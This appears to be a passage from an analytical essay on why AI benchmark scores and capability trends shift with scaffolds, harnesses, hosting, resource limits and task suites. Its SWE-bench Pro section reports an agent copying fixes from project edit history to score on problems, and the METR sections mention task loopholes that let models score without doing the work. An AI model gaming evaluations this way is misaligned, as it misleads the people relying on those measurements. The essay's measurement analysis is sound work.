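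The spread of models also matters, as the invented fourth model shows, but it can't explain the 85-fold ratio. Bandel and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, all leading models.

Averaging over benchmarks can hide the scaffold's effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 switches from the specialised scaffold to the general-purpose one, it loses 34 points on SWE-bench Verified Mini but gains 44 on GAIA. Averaged over both tests, the two kinds of scaffold are only five points apart, so the scaffold seems to matter little despite its large effect on each test. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) summarises Bandel and colleagues' results similarly, saying that the model explains more of the overall variation but the agent's design still matters for a given model. The later version of *General Agent Evaluation* extends the comparison to five models, two of them open-weight.

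How much the scaffold appears to matter also depends on the scale used to measure scores. Gundlach and colleagues converted scores to logits and regressed them on the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's cost. These two variables explained about half of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the scaffolds to the regression improved the fit more than adding the models did.

Holding cost fixed understates how much the model matters in this comparison, because stronger models often cost more to run and the cost variable absorbs some of the difference between models. The logit scale also magnifies differences between very low scores, which incompatible scaffolds often produce. A rise from 2% to 10% adds 1.7 logits, compared with 0.3 for a rise from 50% to 58%. Most scaffolds in the data ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

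Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

Researchers can't use any of these variance shares to correct a trend, because the shares describe a particular set of models and scaffolds, and most capability trend datasets contain a different set. Even a scaffold that explains little of the variation will bias the trend's slope if testers use it only for recent models.

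### Ranking models and ranking systems

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to offer some reassurance. Across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, rankings stayed stable when the scaffolds changed, although score predictions got worse.

Ndzomga tested whether a small selection of tasks could reproduce the full test's ranking of agents, each a model with its scaffold. He found that a short test is usually enough to determine which of two agents is better, even when their scaffolds are unfamiliar. This doesn't show that two models stay in the same order when both switch to another scaffold.

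Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the two kinds of ranking separately. They used 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and estimated the *reliability* of each ranking, meaning the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects lasting differences. For models, with n_T tasks and n_S scaffolds, it is

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT / n_T + σ²_MS / n_S + σ²_e / (n_T × n_S))

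Here σ²_M is the variance of the models' true abilities, averaged over tasks and scaffolds. σ²_MT measures how much some models are better suited to particular tasks, σ²_MS does the same for particular scaffolds, and σ²_e is everything else, including luck. Testing on more tasks shrinks every term divided by n_T, but σ²_MS / n_S shrinks only when testers use more scaffolds.

Suppose the four variances are 1 for σ²_M, 2 for σ²_MT, 0.5 for σ²_MS and 3.3 for σ²_e. With one scaffold and 100 tasks, the reliability is 0.64, and even infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Running the same 25 tasks on each of four scaffolds also takes 100 attempts but gives a reliability of 0.81.

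On the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold. For ranking the models alone it was between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Infinitely many similar tasks would add at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the increase would be from 0.148 to 0.153. (Pooling several benchmarks helps more.)

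These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well results from two scaffolds agree on which models are better. The estimate for Online Mind2Web was 0.15, with a 95% interval from nearly 0 to 0.58. Agreement was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85.

Changing the scaffold can reverse the order of two models. Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51.1% with CORE-Agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 37.8%, but on the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page Opus scores 42.2% and Sonnet 62.2%. Sonnet came out about eight weeks after Opus, so scores appear to fall 13 points over that period with CORE-Agent and rise 20 points with Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two scaffolds' rankings, though only a handful of Claude models had run with both. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping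 the same order when the scaffold changed.

The slope of a trend depends on the size of each gain, so reliable rankings are not enough to measure it. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Their formula also has no term for a scaffold that helps all models equally. Leaving it out is correct for ranking models that have all run with the same scaffolds, because an equal gain doesn't change their order. But if the early models in a trend ran with one scaffold and the later ones with another, that gain changes the slope.

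### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the benchmark's standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

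The two setups differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published a detailed comparison for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. These scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

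| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the standard setup, the model's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, but with the adapted setup it scored almost 97% even without extra reasoning. The model also solved games faster with the adapted setup, and used about half as many tokens on the games it solved with both.

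OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup badly understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The Decoder reports that Sol had scored 7.8% because the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

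*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in The Next Web, points out that OpenAI promoted the 99.9% score when GPT-6 Astra came out. Comparing that score with Sol's 7.8% gives a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the standard setup. On the logit scale, the gains are 9.4 and 3.0, so the mixed comparison makes progress look about three times as fast.

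The standard score is better for tracking what models can do under equal conditions. Every model gets the same interface, and the score still has room to rise, having gone from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% for GPT-6.2. The adapted score went from 99.9% to 100%, so it measures almost none of the newer model's improvement. The adapted setup also depends on features that each company designs for its own models, so it can change from one release to the next.

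The adapted score is the right one for judging what GPT-6.2 can do in practice, because customers can use those features too. It belongs in a separate series with adapted scores for the older models. That series could also reveal a bias in the standard one. If newer models depend more on keeping their reasoning between steps, the standard setup lowers their scores more, and its trend is too shallow. The limited evidence available suggests this is the case. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would add about 16 points, while GPT-6 Astra gained 37 from the adapted setup, although OpenAI's July setup and ARC Prize's adapted one may not be identical.

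## Why do developers' scores and independent runs disagree?

Developers often report higher scores than outside testers do for the same model on the same test. The independent scores in this table come from Epoch AI.

| Model and test | Developer's score | Independent score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% ± 3: average of 16 runs, default temperature, no worked examples | 10 |
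| o3, FrontierMath | Just over 25% (December 2024): prerelease model, heavy compute, 180 problems | About 10% (April 2025): released model, 290 problems | 15 |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 76.3%: high reasoning effort, all 500 problems, OpenAI's scaffold | 68%: 484 problems, simple loop | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, GPQA Diamond | 88.1%: high reasoning effort, no tools | 88% | 0 |

Epoch AI attributed Claude's 10-point gap to different settings, but couldn't tell which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. The gap on this test has since closed, and Epoch AI later found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) and Epoch AI separately published GPT-5.1 scores that fit this finding.

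When the gap between developers' scores and independent runs narrows, the two sources show different trends. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.1, the developers' GPQA scores rise by 23 points and Epoch's by 33. Even if an analyst uses only one kind of source, the slope depends on which kind it is.

On agentic tests the gap has lasted longer. GPT-5 has at least three scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported 74.9% when it released the model, leaving out 23 problems, and three months later reported 72.8% on all 500. Vals AI got 68.8% with a standardised setup. If nothing else changed between OpenAI's two figures, GPT-5 solved only about seven of the 23 omitted problems. Leaving them out would then have raised its score by more than GPT-5 mini's results on the 16 problems missing from Epoch's runs would suggest.

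### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored "a shade over 25%" (Fortune, 2025) on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Four months later Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, notes that both the model and the set of problems had changed between the two tests. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful internal scaffold or more computing power. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said at the announcement that the score came from aggressive compute settings.

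The change of problems can't explain the whole gap if the 290 problems include the original 180. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 additional problems, it would have scored 15.5% on the larger set. At least five points of the gap must then come from differences in the model, scaffold or compute, or from chance.

Leaked answers should have helped o3 in Epoch's run too, so they are a poor explanation for this gap, though some people suspected them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still finalising. The Decoder reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

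OpenAI's figure shows roughly what o3 could do with a lot of compute, while Epoch's shows what the released model did under a standard budget. Starting a series of Epoch scores with OpenAI's figure hides real progress. GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort under Epoch's original budget, so performance in mathematics would seem not to have improved from December 2024 to August 2025. In Epoch's own runs, the score rose from about 10% for o3 to 25% for GPT-5.

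o3-mini had a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% with a Python tool, according to the post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, while Epoch's run put the model below o4-mini, whose scores were between 15% and 19%.

By March 2026, OpenAI and Epoch were reporting the same scores for GPT-5.4 Pro on both Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. OpenAI's Tier 4 scores for three other configurations were 18.8%, 27.1% and 31.3%, which match 9, 13 and 15 correct answers on Epoch's private set of 48 problems. OpenAI was probably using the same questions by then, and may have been quoting Epoch's runs.

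### Why developers score higher

Developers know which prompts and tools suit their models and can build a scaffold to match. They can also allow more reasoning or more attempts per problem, as OpenAI did for o1 on AIME. Some adjustments are small and disclosed. For one customer-service test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a short, generally helpful extra prompt and said so in a footnote.

Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI noted in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the scores "are the maximum at any effort". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft sent to journalists listed the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published post listed it as over 99.9%. Those figures closely match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort with the adapted setup, so OpenAI may simply have switched to reporting the best of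 the six effort levels. All six scores are close to 100%, so picking the best one inflates the result very little.

Scores in the same post kept changing after publication. At 2:23 p.m. on 3 September, the post listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 83%. Three hours later Sol led by 80.5% to 78%, and by the next evening both models were at 83%. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure used a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Forlini it was looking into changing that figure back.

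Not every change favoured OpenAI, since two Anthropic models gained points on a medical test. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that its fixes gave its best estimate of available performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical, saying that rerunning tests under different conditions is quick and good for marketing. The changes alone don't show who is right, but anyone who copied scores from the post into a dataset that afternoon may have figures that OpenAI has since revised.

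### SWE-bench Pro with two kinds of scaffold

Scale AI does its own runs of models on SWE-bench Pro, with a standard scaffold. This table compares its scores on the public split, from Deng and colleagues' leaderboard, with the developers' own scores.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Scale AI's score (%) | Scale AI's scaffold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6 | 29.9 | SWE-Agent | 25.7 |
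| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.4 | 41.0 | SWE-Agent | 15.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 45.9 | SWE-Agent | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 46.1 | mini-swe-agent | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 51.9 | mini-swe-agent | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 59.1 | mini-swe-agent | −1.4 |

OpenAI's launch post is the source of the developer's scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The figures for GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini come second-hand from Morph.

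The "standard" scaffold changed partway down the table, and the average gap between developers' and independent scores fell from about 16 points to 3. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's scores rise by 2 points and Scale AI's by 29. An analyst who used only Scale's leaderboard, believing that it held conditions fixed, could still find a large jump in coding ability that OpenAI's own figures don't show.

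The scaffold is probably not the only reason. Scale's entry for GPT-5.2 gives no reasoning level, while its entry for GPT-5.4 specifies extra high. OpenAI's interface ran the earlier GPT-5.1 without reasoning unless the tester asked for it. If GPT-5.2 had the same default and Scale left it unchanged, Scale's 29.9% comes from a much weaker configuration than OpenAI's 55.6%. Scale also ran some older entries with at most 50 turns. It capped the runs for its original paper at $2 per problem, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this "limits the model performance".

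Independent scores can also be too high if agents copy the fix from a project's edit history. Morph cites a bug report in which Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 21 of 100 problems with mini-swe-agent. The scaffold's maintainers closed the report in March 2026, but Scale hasn't said whether its runs used the repaired version.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hid the edit history and blocked access to GitHub, where the fixes are also available. It then ran three OpenAI models with Terminus-2, a plain command-line scaffold, and again with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

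| Model, at extra high effort | Terminus-2 (%) | Codex (%) | OpenAI's score (%) | Part of the gap that Codex closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 | 4.2 of 7.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 12.4 of 16.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 14.7 of 15.0 points |

Switching to the developer's scaffold explains most of each gap, and nearly all of it for the smallest model. The remaining 3 to 4 points for the two larger models could be chance, since a score on 731 problems has a standard error of almost 2 points. They could also come from differences in hardware (CAIS gave each problem eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory) or from the blocked shortcuts, if OpenAI left those open.

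Anthropic's models didn't need a special scaffold to at least roughly match Anthropic's reported scores. With Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, close to Anthropic's 51.6%, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, 3.3 points above Anthropic's figure. Which company is ahead therefore depends on the source. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points on the developers' scores but trails by 6.2 when both use Terminus-2.

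The choice of scaffold also affects the slope of OpenAI's trend. CAIS found that OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat the plainer Terminus-2 by about 25 points for GPT-5 but only 4 for GPT-5.4. Progress between the two models is therefore about 21 points larger with Terminus-2 than with Codex. Both measurements are legitimate, but much of the gain with Terminus-2 reflects the newer model's ability to manage without tools made for it.

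Two independent testers can disagree as much as a tester and a developer do. Scale AI's score for GPT-5.4 is 8.6 points above CAIS's Terminus-2 score, although both used simple command-line scaffolds. Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower in Scale's run than in CAIS's, which counts against cheating as the explanation, because cheating should have raised its score in Scale's run too.

### When an independent run is too low

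Outsiders may reach a model through an interface that doesn't support all its features. The largest reported difference is MiniMax's 23 points on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. MiniMax has an interest in promoting its own interface, so an outside replication would be useful. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. According to its documentation, Epoch uses the older interface for OpenAI's models, which might account for some of the 8-point gap for GPT-5.1.

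Epoch AI's own setup may account for more of the disagreement. In February 2026, Epoch overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and reran key models, whose scores rose significantly. Its chart now shows only the new results by default, which avoids a jump between the old and new scores. Someone who added the new scores to a previously downloaded set would still get that jump.

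Even developers sometimes use the wrong settings. OpenAI first reported a score of 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer from screenshots. It later raised the score to 74.0%, using a new setting that keeps the screenshots at full resolution. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, so its measured gain over GPT-5.3-Codex is about 10 points or one point, depending on when an analyst copied the older model's score.

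For open-weight models, the hosting company matters as well. Epoch AI ran five of them on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, changing nothing else and averaging four runs. Scores depended on the host for every model. Epoch found several faults:

- Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, or returned empty or truncated answers.
- Some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on this test, and Epoch had to drop hosts that couldn't provide them.
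- A few requests hit a ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.
- One host, Amazon Bedrock, never received the reasoning setting from the service that passed on Epoch's requests, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

For this experiment Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it doesn't normally do in its published results. The cost of that rule is simple to estimate. If a share f of requests fails at random,

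measured score = true score × (1 − f)

A model that would otherwise score 80% gets about 75% if 6% of its requests fail and are marked wrong. Failures are probably more common on hard questions, which need longer answers that are more likely to hit a limit. Dropping the affected runs can leave a model without a score at some settings. ARC Prize left o3's high-effort results off its leaderboard because the model so often returned nothing.

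These faults can bias a trend as well as individual scores. Hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse when it was new than they served the established Qwen3, and Epoch says other releases had similar early bugs. Independent testers want to run new models immediately, so the latest scores in an independent series are the most likely to be too low. The trend will then seem to slow unless someone reruns those models after the hosts have fixed their bugs.

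### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic found that differences in enforcing resource limits were another cause when its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. In this test, an agent completes command-line tasks inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of processor time and memory. The benchmark recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

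In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the test under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit, while keeping the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same.

| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
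| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

The first increase in resources made the test more reliable but not measurably easier, because most of the agents whose containers had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain.

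The difference came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either limit. The limit therefore affects whether the test favors economical agents or agents that make good use of ample resources.

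The effect had the same direction in other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each. Those tasks need less memory, and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the interface slows down in heavy traffic, but they didn't measure this.

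Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic leaderboards until the testers have documented and matched their resources. That threshold is reasonable for testers with moderately different hardware, whose scores differed by just under 2 points in the experiment. It is too low when one tester enforces strict resource limits and another enforces none. If a switch from strict limits to none raised scores by 6 points halfway through a two-year series, the trend would be too steep by 4.5 points a year.

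### Errors and different questions

A score is wrong if the model's host cut off its answers or ignored the reasoning setting, if a brief memory spike killed the container, or if the agent copied the fix from the code's edit history. Analysts should replace such a score once someone has rerun the test properly.

The gap between GPT-5.4's scores in Codex and Terminus-2 is different, because both scores are right. The Codex score measures the model as a Codex customer uses it, and the Terminus-2 score measures it with the same tools as its rivals. o3's 25% and 10% are probably also both right for the conditions they were measured under, although nobody outside OpenAI can check the 25%. Averaging two such scores would give a number that doesn't describe the model under either set of conditions. A score from a poorly supported interface is harder to classify, because it understates the model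 but is accurate for a customer who has to use that interface.

The gap biases a trend's slope if the share of self-reported scores changes over time, and it does. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so new scores for its models on that test have to come from outsiders such as Vals AI, which could make OpenAI's progress look slower than it is. On SWE-bench Pro, the self-reported share is rising. Morph's November 2026 listing has no Scale AI result on the public split for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5.

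In the six SWE-bench Pro pairs above, the developer's score is on average 9 points higher than Scale AI's. If a two-year series switched from Scale AI's scores to developers' scores halfway through, that gap would add about 7 points a year to the slope. Subtracting 9 points from the later scores wouldn't reliably correct this, because the gaps range from −1 to 26 points.

Source labels can also be misleading. Morph lists 61.5% as the self-reported score for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but Scale AI reports exactly the same figure, so one may be a copy of the other. That is also Scale's highest score for any model. The highest self-reported score is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, and no standard run yet shows how much of the 28-point difference comes from the model.

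## How much have published trends moved when the measurement changed?

Testers rarely remeasure old models after changing a test, so outsiders mostly have to estimate the biases described so far. METR's time horizons are an exception. In January 2026, METR changed the tasks and software it uses to measure them, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and published the new figures beside the old ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two fits used mostly the same models.

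### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Calculating one requires knowing how long each task takes people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks in the January suite have no valid measurement, so an expert's value is used instead.

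Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logit of p is linear in the logarithm of t.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. For 80%, the formula is

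80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes.

Tasks at a model's 50% horizon can differ widely in how often the model completes them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. METR's choice of tasks at a given length can therefore move the horizon a lot.

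### What changed in January 2026

METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 others, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. The 102 tasks that carried over unchanged make up 45% of the new suite. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people successfully on five of those 31.

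METR also switched its evaluation harness from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold and 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold |
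| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold and 17-fold |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% more rapid progress, which is about how much the doubling time shrank. Growth factors show the consequences better. Two forecasts that start from the same horizon but use the two different doubling times differ by a factor of about 1.5 after one year and 2.2 after two.

On the new suite, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by 32%, more than the 21% reduction from changing the suite.

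### Why the slope got steeper

METR published old and new horizons for these seven models, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

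The horizon estimates fell for the early models and rose for the recent ones, so the change correlates with release date, and the bias formula gives a steeper slope. A line fitted to the logarithms of these seven horizons gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old figures and 138 days with the new ones. The doubling time in METR's own fit changed by the same proportion, so the different choice of models probably contributed little.

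The lower estimates for the two GPT-4 versions, both from 2023, account for nearly three quarters of the steepening in this seven-model fit, because those models are furthest from the average release date. The large rise for GPT-5 accounts for only about 13%. A reader could easily mistake the shorter doubling time for news about recent models.

The trend since 2019 hardly moved because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Adding those three models to the seven above puts the average release date in the second half of 2023, between the two GPT-4 versions. Lowering the estimate for the earlier version therefore makes the trend line steeper, while lowering the estimate for the later one makes it flatter. The longer span of dates also reduces how much changes to the recent models' estimates affect the slope.

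So the unchanged long-run doubling time of 196 days is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If the new suite had halved the horizons of the three oldest models too, the doubling time would be about 180 days. Their horizons are unlikely to have fallen that much, though, because METR added tasks only from its HCAST collection, and the estimates for the weakest models probably rest on a separate set of very short tasks.

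METR's new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but METR notes that this is a weak test, because the intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would give the two suites slightly different trends. If so, neither 165 nor 131 days is simply a mistake. METR has good reason to prefer the new suite, as it does, because it has fewer faulty tasks and lowers the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

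### What the choice of trend does to a forecast

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her earlier forecast of the record for the end of that year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster.

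Starting from the new suite's 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, each of METR's new doubling times gives a different figure for the end of 2026:

- 22 hours with the trend since 2019;
- 45 hours with the trend since 2023;
- about 124 hours with the trend since 2024.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and was measured at about 12 hours, which led Cotra to call her forecast much too conservative. But the measurement's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The three trends predicted 7 to 9.5 hours for the model's release date, all within that interval, so this measurement couldn't show which trend was right. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the suite had few long tasks left that could separate strong models.

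### Separating the tasks from the software

METR ran some models on the same tasks with both harnesses, so those models serve as bridge models for the software change. The horizons are again in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
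| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

Moving from the Vivaria harness to Inspect made almost no difference on the new tasks. On the old tasks, o3's result fell 17% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose 34%. When METR compared results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR suggests that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the agent scaffold and prompts, which changed along with the harness.

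The total change for o3, from 94 to 119 minutes, can't be uniquely divided into a task effect and a software effect. If METR had changed the tasks first, the new tasks would have added 22 minutes and the new software 3. If it had changed the software first, the new software would have subtracted 16 minutes and the new tasks would have added 41. Some of this difference is random variation between runs, but it is still a problem for publishing a single correction for the move to Inspect.

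METR concludes that most of the changes come from the tasks and run-to-run noise, and a relatively small share from the software. This looks right for individual models but is less certain for the slope. A trend line through the five models on the old tasks has a doubling time of 121 days in Vivaria and 105 days in Inspect. GPT-4o alone accounts for about four fifths of that difference, so it may well be noise, but a real bias of this size would account for a substantial part of the revision.

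METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria because the model was about to become unavailable, and never moved it to Inspect, so its 35% drop can't come from the new harness. That drop alone accounts for a third of the steepening in the seven-model fit.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own scaffolds

METR mostly measures time horizons with two general scaffolds, the ReAct loop and Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. People have objected that the model developers' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, should do much better.

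In February 2026, METR tested this on the new suite. It measured Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, and compared the results with its existing estimates. To account for chance, it used a *bootstrap*, which randomly resamples the tasks and runs many times and re-estimates the horizon each time.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Share of samples in which the developer's scaffold wins |
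|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

A share near 50% means there is little evidence that either scaffold is better. Codex did worse than Triframe in most samples, but not in enough of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

The Center for AI Safety found that Codex added about 25 points to GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which seems to conflict with METR's result. Both can be right, since the center compared Codex with the plain Terminus-2 scaffold, while METR compared it with Triframe, which METR had built for reasoning models. Triframe may already give GPT-5 much of the help that Codex gives. The two comparisons also used different tasks.

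Products built for programmers have no large advantage here, and the transcripts suggest this is because METR's tasks have no human user to step in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes worked through a fixed plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

METR tested whether the token budget was holding back the result by giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. But METR's adaptations of the two products were rough, and a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better. METR's researcher doubted that the gain would exceed a factor of two. On a trend that doubles every 131 days, a factor of two is more than four months of progress, so the test rules out a huge scaffold effect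 but could have missed one large enough to matter for a trend.

METR also has preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 does better with Triframe. METR picks a scaffold for each model on a small set of development tasks before running the full suite. The series therefore tracks the performance METR can get from each model, using scaffolds that vary between models.

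### The same runs, analysed differently

Some published horizons changed without any new runs. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak models and raise it for strong ones, making the trend too steep. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Later that month METR tested other choices that an analyst could reasonably make:

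| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
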